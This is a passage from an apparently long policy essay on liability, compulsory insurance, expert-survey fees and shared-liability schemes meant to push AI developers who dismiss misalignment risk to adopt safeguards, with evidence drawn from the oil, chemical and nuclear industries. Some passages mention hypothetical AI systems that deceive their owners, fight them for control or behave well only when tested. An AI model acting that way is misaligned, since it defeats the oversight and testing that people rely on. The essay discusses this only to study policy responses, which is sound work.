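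### Preventing the warning instead of the catastrophe

A developer could respond to the threat of punitive damages by eliminating small incidents and leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. The $1 million patch mentioned earlier would do this, saving the $1 billion developer an expected $180 million in punitive damages. Even if the developer's beliefs were accurate, the safeguard would then be worth only $15 million to it, so it would buy the patch and skip the safeguard.

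Weil's formula offers some protection against a patch that works only partly. If it halved the chance of an incident from 50% to 25% without reducing the catastrophic risk, the punitive award would double from $360 million to $720 million, and the developer would still expect to pay $180 million. A developer would lower its expected punitive damages only by reducing N, the catastrophic risk itself. (If courts based CT on actual harm instead, the award wouldn't rise, and the patch would cut the expected bill in half.)

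The protection fails once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. For a developer with $1 billion, this happens when the chance of an incident falls below 18%. If the patch cuts the chance to 5%, the formula sets the award at $3.6 billion. The developer can pay only $1 billion, so its expected payment drops from $180 million to $50 million. A developer could also make lawsuits less likely by not telling victims that its AI caused the harm.

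Weil has acknowledged this problem since 2024. He told AXRP that companies might "iron out all the practically compensable cases" without solving the catastrophic risk. He saw no strong reason to think this was likely, but called it a potential failure that might justify other policies.

The AXRP host, Daniel Filan, raised a related worry that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that even a dangerous system might reveal itself early, because it had narrow goals, cared only about the short term, or tried to seize control and failed. If one system gave no warning, a slightly different version might, so developers would still have some reason to be careful. But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that punitive damages would give developers too little incentive to reduce uninsurable risks that are unlikely to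 produce a warning incident.

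## Requiring insurance or fees priced by someone else

Under any form of damages, the developer estimates for itself how likely it is to have to pay. An insurance premium is due before any accident, and the insurer sets it. If the law requires developers to buy insurance, even a developer that considers misalignment impossible has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

### How a premium replaces the developer's estimate

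Suppose the developer in the running example is strictly liable, and the law requires it to insure the whole $10 billion harm at a fair premium, equal to the expected loss. As in the earlier case without a cap, the safeguard cuts the premium from $200 million to $50 million, so even a developer with q = 0 spends $50 million on the safeguard to save $150 million on the premium.

| Belief factor (q) | Safeguard saves, uninsured | Safeguard saves, fully insured | Releases if it earns more than, uninsured | Releases if it earns more than, fully insured |
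|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $150 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $15 million | $150 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| 0 | $0 | $150 million | $0 | $100 million |

The premium also corrects the decision about whether to release. An uninsured developer with q = 0 releases any system that earns money. Required insurance makes that developer pay $100 million for the safeguard and the premium together, which is the outside estimate of the release's cost to society.

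A startup with $1 billion in assets faces the same premium as Alphabet, so compulsory cover deals with insolvency as well as disbelief.

Real premiums are higher than the expected loss, because insurers add their expenses, a profit and a margin for uncertainty. If the insurer charged twice the expected loss, the safeguard would save $300 million, but the developer would need to earn $150 million to make the release worthwhile.

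### What has to hold

The arithmetic depends on several conditions:

- The law has to require enough cover. For a developer with q = 0, the safeguard saves 1.5% of the insured amount, so the policy must cover about $3.3 billion before the saving reaches $50 million.
- The insurer has to know whether the developer installed the safeguard and keeps it running.
- The premium has to reflect it. An insurer that gives less than a third of the proper discount takes less than $50 million off, and the developer skips the safeguard.
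- The insurer has to be independent of the developer.
- The developer must not be able to avoid the requirement through a shell company or another country.

Requiring insurance does not ensure that an independent insurer sets the premium, because many large corporations own a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A premium paid to a captive stays in the corporate group unless an accident happens, so a founder who expects no accident expects the premium to cost the group nothing. Trout would therefore bar "pure captives", which insure only their parent. Lawmakers would also have to address fronting, in which an outside insurer issues the policy and passes nearly all the risk back to the captive.

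The law could require proof of insurance before a model is released, so that a shell company with no assets would need the same policy as its parent. Foreign developers could face the same requirement. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance, and in 2012 the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying ships that insurance, as recounted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A government could similarly block an uninsured foreign company from selling access to its model. It could not block open weights this way, because people can download them from anywhere.

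The usual advice on deductibles, the part of a loss that a policyholder pays itself, also fails for dismissive developers. Insurance can make people careless (moral hazard), and a deductible gives them a reason to stay careful. But a developer that expects no loss doesn't expect to pay its deductible. If it had to bear the first $7 billion, the safeguard would lower its premium by only 1.5% of the remaining $3 billion, or $45 million, which is too little to make it buy the safeguard. An insurer has to rely on inspections instead, and keep inspecting after the policy starts, because a developer that thinks the safeguard is useless may switch it off once it has the discount.

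### Why voluntary insurance misses these developers

A developer with ample assets and a q of 0.1 values a $10 billion policy at $20 million, a tenth of its fair price, so it won't buy the policy unless the law requires it to.

Voluntary insurance tends to attract customers who already take the risk seriously, a pattern called advantageous selection. Trout cites an American study in which drivers could let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Monitoring made the drivers who accepted 30% safer, but they were already safer on average than those who declined.

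A mandate forces developers who wouldn't otherwise buy insurance to buy it. But if every developer paid the same premium, careful ones would unfairly subsidize reckless ones. To avoid this, the insurer has to set each developer's price separately.

### Weil's proposal: cover that rises with capabilities

In his 2024 article on punitive damages, Weil proposed that the required cover should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 he explained how this would work. The government would set minimum amounts of cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would assess each model based on the computing power used to train it, its results on capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer planned to deploy it. Policies would run for a year and cover everything the developer did. A new frontier training run, a decision to publish the weights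 or an unexpected capability would lead the insurer to reconsider the price.

Suppose the minimum coverage were $1 billion for a model that can't hack without human help and $10 billion for one that can. At a 2% risk, gaining that ability would raise the premium from $20 million to $200 million. A developer would then have equally good reasons to remove the ability and to hide it, so someone else would have to run the tests.

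Insurers charge more when they can't tell how large a risk is. Weil calls this surcharge "a tax on opacity and misalignment". It would reduce a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of its model's risks, since a developer that had never studied its model would pay more.

Weil offers required insurance as an alternative to private verifiers that developers choose and pay. An insurer that approves a dangerous model loses its own money. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, and Weil thinks an amendment could tie their work to insurance.

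Weil acknowledges that the incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. The earlier example of a 0.2% chance of a $100 billion harm would add only $20 million to the premium on a $10 billion policy. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep government oversight for the risks that premiums leave out.

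### Trout's proposal: a narrow mandate and an industry mutual

Trout warns that a badly designed mandate would achieve very little. If lawmakers required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, he expects that insurers would compete for the business, do little research and wait to learn the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

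His own mandate would apply to a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophes. The developers would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an outside insurer with a strong financial rating. The policy couldn't exclude disasters that insurers usually avoid covering, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

In the running example, requiring a $2 billion policy at a fair price wouldn't lead the developer to buy the safeguard, because the safeguard would save only $30 million. But insurers told Trout they would charge roughly 6% to 10% of the insured amount, even for much smaller policies. At 8%, the premium would be $160 million. If the safeguard cut that by three quarters, it would save $120 million and the developer would buy it. The insurer could also refuse to cover anyone without the safeguard. An insurer with competitors might hesitate to do that, since the developer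 could go elsewhere, but Trout expects his mandate to produce a single insurer.

Trout doubts that insurers would offer much more than $500 million of coverage each without government pressure. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would return any surplus to the developers, and they could lend it engineers who understand the technology. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects that to cost developers more, so he treats it as a threat to get them to form the mutual.

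A mutual's prices would partly depend on what its members believe. Suppose five developers have equal say, the mutual prices risk at their average belief factor, and it covers the full $10 billion. If four are accurate and one has q = 0, the average is 0.8 and the safeguard earns a $120 million discount, so the dismissive member buys the safeguard. If four have q = 0 and one is accurate, the average is 0.2 and the discount is $30 million, so the dismissive members don't buy it. A mutual can therefore correct one reckless company but can do little about a mistake that most of the industry shares. A joint underwriting association doesn't have this weakness, because developers don't own it.

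Members might also use the mutual against a competitor. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but still forbids boycotts, so a mutual couldn't exclude a rival arbitrarily.

Under negligence, a single insurer has a reason not to fund new safety research, because a better safeguard can raise the standard of care for every company the insurer covers. Strict liability removes that reason, and Trout considers it a better match for his mandate.

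### Government fees set by a survey of experts

Trout proposed in 2024 that the government charge developers directly for uninsurable risks such as human extinction. Any company training a model above a certain size would have to join a government indemnity program and pay a fee for each training run. An agency would put a value on various disasters, and surveyed experts would estimate how likely each one is.

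The developer pays the fee before training begins, so it doesn't depend on a lawsuit, a warning incident or anyone surviving to collect. In the earlier example of a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss, the fee would be $1 billion.

Experts might answer carelessly or lie, so Trout would pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

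score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share the group predicted would give it)

Suppose 100 experts say whether a training run has at least a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. Forty say yes, and they predict that 35% of the group will say yes. Sixty say no, and they predict that 20% will say yes. The geometric mean of all 100 predictions is 25%.

- "Yes" scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47.
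- "No" scores about −0.20, because 60% gave that answer and the group predicted 74%.

The minority does better here, because its view was surprisingly common. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. The experts who said yes expected a larger share of yes answers than the other experts did. Each expert therefore thinks the group underestimates how common his or her view is, and so expects to score best by answering honestly. This holds only if each expert believes that most of the others are honest, so Trout would fill the panel mainly with independent experts, fine anyone who colluded and forbid participants from polling each other beforehand.

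Developers would take part in the survey, although they have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests calculating each developer's fee without its own answer. This would also prevent a developer that sincerely believes the risk is zero (q = 0) from lowering its own fee by saying so. The method rewards honesty, but an honest panel can still be wrong. If the experts share the developer's low estimate, the fee will also be low.

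Trout's sample question is about how likely a disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on that question alone would be the same with or without the $50 million safeguard, so a developer with q = 0 would train fewer large models but wouldn't make them safer. Trout criticizes the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants for this flaw, since they depended only on a plant's maximum power. To avoid it, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, and the experts would need enough access to judge them.

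He would spend the revenue partly on safety research, through a matching rule called quadratic financing. The rule adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would get $16 million, including $12 million from the government. A single developer that gave $4 million would get no match. The rule favors research that several companies want, since each would otherwise wait for the others to pay. Even a developer that dismisses misalignment risk might contribute if the results were likely to lower its fee.

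### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever damages the responsible company can't. The idea comes from state guaranty funds, in which insurers cover the unpaid claims of a member that fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

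This doesn't directly give a developer with q = 0 a reason to take more care, because it would still pay only after an accident, but it does give its competitors a reason to reduce the risk. Suppose the dismissive developer has $1 billion, so four others would owe the remaining $9 billion. The safeguard saves them 1.5% of that, or $135 million. If they share equally, each saves about $34 million. None would pay for the $50 million safeguard alone, but any two would gain by buying it together. They might also negotiate common safety rules, or set up a mutual insurer with better terms for members that follow them. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such agreements were legal.

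In the cleanest version of Friedman's proposal, competitors pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, which limits moral hazard. But a dismissive developer with $100 billion could pay for the $10 billion harm itself, so its competitors would have no stake in its safety. Friedman also considers a fixed trigger for competitors' payments. If it were set at $2 billion, the incentives would match those in Weil's plan to split damages among all frontier developers. Competitors would have reason to press for the safeguard, but even a developer that estimated the risk accurately wouldn't buy it on its own.

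His formula bases each developer's share on computing power and revenue, which measure size, so buying the safeguard would not lower a company's share. Friedman also warns that the scheme depends on the underlying liability law. If victims rarely win their lawsuits, competitors have little reason to fear liability.

### Foom liability

"Foom" is a nickname for an AI rapidly improving itself until nobody can control it. Robin Hanson thinks this unlikely, but in 2023 he proposed his rule of multiplying damages for each warning sign as an alternative to halting AI development. Developers would be strictly liable for damages D:

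D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the harm to the victims, M is a minimum amount that lawmakers choose, F is a multiplier above 1, and N is the number of signs that helped cause the harm. His eight signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception, careless monitoring by the owner, and an AI fighting its owner for control.

With compulsory insurance, the rule can influence a developer that expects no accident. Suppose M is zero, F is 2, and the $20 million incident from the running example involves four signs. The damages are then $320 million. The safeguard reduces the chance of the incident from 50% to 25%, so it cuts a fair premium from $160 million to $80 million. The $80 million saving is more than the safeguard's $50 million cost.

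The insurer can set this price by estimating the chance of a small incident and guessing how many signs a court would count, without estimating the chance of a takeover. Every new incident improves both estimates. But the $1 million patch that stops only the small incidents would save the full $160 million, and the safeguard would then save nothing more under this rule. The safeguard would be worthwhile only if the insurer also covered the $10 billion harm. Lawmakers would also have to allow insurance for the extra damages, which some states forbid when the damages are punitive.

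### Insurers that refuse the risk

In 2026, many American insurers were moving away from covering AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI introduced by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) from general liability policies. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products.

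More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions, according to CSIS. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most. Insurers may not use the exclusions after approval, and AIG said it had no current plans to. But some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley's version excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could endanger a defendant's cover just by alleging that AI was involved. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned Saini in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

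These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than the companies that build it. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. If such a policy were priced fairly, the safeguard would cut its premium by $4.5 million. Specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

CSIS blames the retreat largely on insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI and on the risk that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. It recommends a public database of AI incidents, a federal backstop and licensed verifiers. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored the study, so the recommendation on verifiers deserves some caution, though the sponsorship doesn't affect the filings.

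Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some claims and a specialist market will develop. They may well be right about chatbot errors and other everyday losses, but the policies on sale in 2026 were far too small to cover a $10 billion harm.

### Insurers that dismiss it too

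An insurer that shares the developer's doubts about misalignment risk will offer too small a discount for the safeguard. If the insurer puts the risk at less than a third of the outside estimate, the safeguard saves the developer less than it costs. The same threshold applies to an uninsured developer under strict liability.

Competition can make this more likely. Insurers bidding for a customer face the same winner's curse as developers racing to release. Suppose five insurers honestly estimate the 2% risk, and the lowest estimate is again 0.4%. The insurer with that estimate charges $40 million to cover the full $10 billion and offers a $30 million discount for using the safeguard. A dismissive developer chooses this insurer because its policy is the cheapest, and skips the safeguard because the discount is less than the safeguard's cost.

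Trout thinks established insurers have learned to guard against this by charging more for uncertain risks. But he expects some to underprice a new kind of cover on purpose, to win customers and collect data. Capital rules give limited protection. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence. A 2% risk spread over ten years is about 0.2% a year, so an insurer with no other large risks could meet that standard without holding money for the $10 billion harm.

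Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers price a risk fairly well once they recognize it, even with little data. The risks that ruin insurers are those nobody had considered, such as the September 11 attacks, which cost insurers $32.5 billion and led many to limit or stop terrorism cover. He therefore proposes requiring AI insurers to study disaster scenarios regularly. People have already described misalignment risk at length, but insurers have much less information about how likely it is.

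### The lesson of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers became better at limiting claims than at preventing attacks, and they expect the same of AI insurers. Companies seldom had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires, which often missed technical details such as how a company had set up its encryption. Closer inspections would have annoyed customers, who could switch to a less demanding insurer.

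Most cyber insurance premiums depended on a company's revenue and industry, and a customer that improved its security often got no discount. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Their lawyers kept investigations secret, which helped limit claims but also made it harder to learn which precautions worked.

If AI insurers behave this way, the developer in the running example might pay $200 million with or without the safeguard. A developer with q = 0 would then have no reason to buy the safeguard.

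Trout replies that even a crude premium slows companies down. In this example, the developer releases only systems that earn more than $200 million, but without insurance it would release any profitable system. That is a large improvement, though every system it releases still carries the full 2% risk.

Insurers can also require a precaution without knowing exactly what it is worth. Cyber insurers now agree on a few basic controls, including multi-factor authentication, and some continuously scan their customers' systems. Trout points out that an AI insurer could attack a model in tests, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor. These tests should find many ordinary faults, but they would be less reliable at catching a misaligned system that behaves well whenever it is tested.

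To keep insurers from spending on lawyers instead of safety, he recommends strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court, and laws that make companies disclose incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with such laws and expect much less from insurance.

The record of cyber insurance is stronger evidence against a competitive market like Weil's than against Trout's single insurer. Cyber insurers had thousands of customers who could leave. A single insurer with five customers and $2 billion at stake on each could afford to employ its own researchers, and a developer that disliked their questions could not switch to another insurer.

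### When a mandate becomes a ban

If the law requires $10 billion of cover and nobody will sell it, no developer can legally release its system. Whether that is a good result depends on why insurers refuse. Weil is right that an unaffordable premium can be a useful warning when the insurer has studied the system and found it dangerous. But an insurer may refuse only because it doesn't have $10 billion to risk, in which case the refusal isn't evidence about the system.

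A release that would earn $500 million and cost $100 million in total, including the safeguard and the remaining risk, should go ahead. But if the developer must carry $10 billion in coverage and insurers charge 10% of that amount, the premium is $1 billion and the developer cancels the release. If no insurer will cover $10 billion at any price, the developer has to cancel even a much safer release. Trout says that stopping AI development for lack of insurance would be "a pyrrhic victory".

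Most of the obvious solutions weaken the incentive again. Lawmakers could let rich developers set aside $10 billion of their own money instead of buying insurance, but a developer that expects no accident expects to get all of it back whether or not it adopts the safeguard. Lawmakers could also lower the requirement to $500 million, which insurers might cover, but at a fair price the safeguard would then save the developer only $7.5 million in premiums.

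Government could cover the largest losses. CSIS describes a plan from a coalition of insurers, brokers and researchers in which each developer would carry about $500 million of private insurance, an industry fund would cover the next tens of billions, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. To influence a dismissive developer, the fund would have to collect in advance and charge less to developers with better safeguards. Nuclear operators pay into their fund only after an accident, and a developer with q = 0 would ignore a payment due only then.

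The law therefore has to require someone to quote a price when private insurers won't. That could be a joint underwriting association, or a government program that charges fees based on expert surveys until private insurers are ready to take over. If either used the outside estimate in the running example, the developer with the $500 million release would pay $50 million for the safeguard and $50 million for cover, and the release would go ahead.

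## Testing the design against evidence from other industries

So far, the case for compulsory insurance has rested on arithmetic. Oil, chemical and nuclear companies have been subject to strict liability, bonds and insurance requirements for decades, so researchers can study the effects of those rules. The weakness of most of these studies for this purpose is that the data rarely show whether a company took too little care because it didn't believe in the danger or because it expected someone else to pay for the harm.

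### Moving the hazard to a smaller company

In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin 1999) recounts that the government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company never paid because by then it was worth $32.

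Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, suspected that many companies were doing the same. Workplace chemicals can cause diseases that take decades to appear, so a small company can close before anyone sues. They ran regressions on small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, while liability law was changing quickly, and found that greater exposure to lawsuits was associated with more small firms in hazardous work.

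However, an increase in the number of small firms doesn't necessarily mean that firms are escaping liability. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that higher liability can attract new firms even when every firm can pay in full. In his example, a firm that produces y units causes damage of b + βy² in an accident, and its most efficient output is √(b/β). If the law quadruples β, each firm halves its output, and new firms can enter to supply the rest.

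*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a study of old oil and gas wells by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, comes closer to showing firms escaping liability. It followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Owners have to plug a well at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. The NBER's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that firms that had bought a non-producing well were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged it after five years than firms that had kept theirs. For wells sold by one small firm to another, the gap was about 13 points compared with wells that large firms kept. Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small firm with low costs can profitably run a poor well for longer.

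A company that sells a well to avoid plugging it expects that it would otherwise have to pay, as does a chemical company that hands off a dangerous process for fear of lawsuits. If AI developers start putting their riskiest systems into thinly funded subsidiaries, it will suggest that somebody at those companies, perhaps only the lawyers, takes the risk seriously, because a developer that saw no risk (q = 0) would have no reason to do this.

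### When parent companies gained protection

The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from a legal change that companies didn't choose. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst ones. Until 1998, appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for the site of an insolvent subsidiary. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *United States v. Bestfoods*, so a parent would generally pay only if it had run the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form.

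Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where the ruling gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. Their data covered nearly 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the newly protected group released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the other plants and made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes. Production and employment barely changed, so the extra waste probably came from weaker precautions rather than increased production.

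The increase was concentrated among subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's model predicts. The plants reported their own emissions, but the government audits the figures, and errors would distort the comparison only if they changed differently in the two groups.

The chemicals were just as dangerous after the ruling, so the companies that responded must have expected to pay something before it. They didn't have to believe their waste was harmful, only that the government might make them pay for it. A company that expected to pay nothing would have behaved the same way before and after the ruling, and an average across companies can't show which ones did. The study is therefore good evidence that shielding parent companies from liability reduces care among companies that expect to pay, but it is almost no evidence about companies that dismiss the risk.

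Internal documents can establish whether a company believed its activity was dangerous. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) read the papers that DuPont had to disclose in lawsuits over C8, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. They found that DuPont understood the danger and that polluting was a reasonable gamble for the company given its chance of never having to pay, even though prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. Akey and Appel cite this study to make the point that a company can be well aware of its liability without being deterred. A better chance of detection would have changed DuPont's calculation, but it would not change the behavior of a developer that believes there is no harm to detect.

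### Strict liability against negligence

American states offer a rough test of strict liability against negligence. Many have their own versions of Superfund, and the number that used strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while the rest relied on negligence. Alberini and Austin compared injuries from chemical spills across states and years. In their initial comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. Allowing for fixed differences between states cut the excess to about 40%.

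But states with bad spills were also more likely to adopt strict liability. Once the model accounted for that, the result reversed, and strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries. It would be rash to rely on the exact figure, because the reversal depends on how well the model predicts which states would change their laws, and the software couldn't compute the standard errors the method requires.

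The reversal matters for AI whatever the true number is. States are passing AI laws partly in response to incidents, so a simple comparison of states a few years from now could make the toughest laws appear to cause accidents.

Alberini and Austin also found a sign of the Kepone problem. In states with strict liability, injuries rose with the number of small manufacturing plants but not with the number of large ones. In states with negligence rules, they rose with the number of large plants. Risky work may have moved to firms that couldn't pay damages. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but did not necessarily become more numerous.

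In a laboratory experiment, the researcher assigns the liability rule, so the results don't depend on why a state adopted it. Vera Angelova, Olivier Armantier, Giuseppe Attanasi and Yolande Hiriart (2014) had participants play firms that could pay to make an accident less likely. Strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both worked better than no liability. Firms that couldn't afford the full damages spent as much on safety as firms that could. Participants also took far more care without liability than the theory predicted, so liability added less than expected.

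In an experiment by Bruno Deffains, Romain Espinosa and Claude Fluet (2019), liability rules made people more considerate of strangers even when enforcement was too weak to make good behavior profitable. Strict liability seemed to have the larger effect. People may therefore learn from a legal duty what they owe to others, so liability might influence even developers who expect to pay little in damages. But the participants knew that their choices could hurt someone, whereas a founder who thinks misalignment is science fiction can fully accept the duty and still believe it requires no action.

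In another experiment, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) asked participants to bid for insurance against losses of known probability. When the chance was 1%, many bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss. The people who bid nothing hadn't disputed the odds, but they acted as if q were zero. Persuading a company to accept the 2% figure therefore might not be enough to make it buy the $50 million safeguard.

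### Texas drillers who had to post bonds

Texas provides the closest test of compulsory cover. A 2001 law required every oil and gas producer to post a bond, which is a promise from an outside company to pay if the producer leaves damage behind. That company charges more for a producer with few assets or a bad safety record. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the law's effects.

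Many small producers left the industry. The table, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, shows the share of established firms that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Firms, by output | 2001 | 2002, when bonds became compulsory | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
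| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small drillers that left altogether had the worst environmental records. Most of their better wells kept operating under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of firms, nearly 13% of high-quality leases changed hands that year, compared with about 4% in the surrounding years. The small firms that stayed reduced their output by about 5%.

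Pollution fell as well. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The blowout figure is the most relevant to AI, because blowouts are rare accidents, whereas an old well is a certain expense. It is also the weakest evidence, because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies and instead compared statewide totals before and after June 2001, when the legislature passed the law. Comparing Texas with Louisiana reduces the estimated drop to 51%. The other Texas rule changes of 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, so they are unlikely to have caused the drop.

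Four fifths of the drillers in Boomhower's study earned less than about $1 million a year, and the smallest fifth earned less than $27,000, so plugging one well could cost more than a year's revenue. Drillers could therefore have had a financial reason to leave a well unplugged even if they took the risk seriously. Some may also have thought that blowouts happened only to other people. The bond would have worked on them too, since the fee was due whatever they believed, but the study can't separate the two groups.

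The Texas evidence supports requiring coverage from AI startups with risky systems and little money. It is much less informative about companies like Alphabet or Anthropic. The largest drillers hardly reacted to the bonds, presumably because they could already pay and had better records. A very large AI developer could likewise treat a modest requirement as a minor expense, but without the better record that made the large drillers' weak response harmless in Texas.

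### Nuclear operators before and after Three Mile Island

Operators who underrated the risk of a disaster are easier to find in nuclear power. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. John Kemeny's presidential commission, which investigated the accident, found that after years without injuries to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had grown "into a conviction".

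In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake while the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again with worse results, but the company never passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took over a decade and cost about $1 billion, more than three times the plant's property insurance and far more than the roughly $71 million that insurers paid in claims and litigation costs. The owner therefore already had a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, apart from any liability to others. Its failure to do so suggests disbelief, or at least inattention, more than an expectation that others would pay. An AI developer may have even less reason to be careful, since an agent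 can rob strangers without damaging its developer's data centers.

Insurers seem to have judged the danger of nuclear accidents better than the government did. A 1975 government-commissioned study put the chance of serious core damage at 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. Trout describes a 1981 analysis of insurance premiums that implied insurers were assuming a chance of about 1 in 400. For 70 reactors, the government study's estimate means one accident every 286 years, and the insurers' means one about every 6 years. A 1992 review of the industry's history found the insurers' figure more accurate.

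An operator that trusted the official figure would have had a belief factor of 0.02 relative to the insurers' figure. With that belief factor, the developer in the running example would value its $50 million safeguard at $3 million. But the premium study came out two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have learned from the accident too. Part of their apparent pessimism may also have been the margin insurers usually add for uncertainty.

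Three organizations now put pressure on American reactor operators. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a pool of insurance companies that dates from the 1950s. The operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), their own mutual insurer, soon afterwards.

| | ANI | NEIL | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
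| Who controls it | Insurance companies | Reactor operators | Reactor operators |
| What it covers | Harm to the public | Mainly damage to the operators' own plants | Nothing |
| Main means of pressure | Inspections and surcharges | Members must belong to INPO | Inspections, peer pressure and warnings to boards |

ANI's engineers inspect each plant and set a rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. The ratings correlate with regulators' reports and with INPO's own safety index, so the inspectors seem to be measuring something real. But the average premium for a one-reactor site is about $1.1 million, roughly what a large reactor earns from a day's electricity, so doubling it would hardly worry an operator. ANI's pool also existed for more than 20 years before the Three Mile Island accident and didn't prevent it.

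INPO probably did more. Trout draws on a 1996 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, which describes an electric company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO broke its usual confidentiality and shared the warnings with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs. Operators tolerated this because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Federal regulators tightened their own rules in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later improvement was due to INPO.

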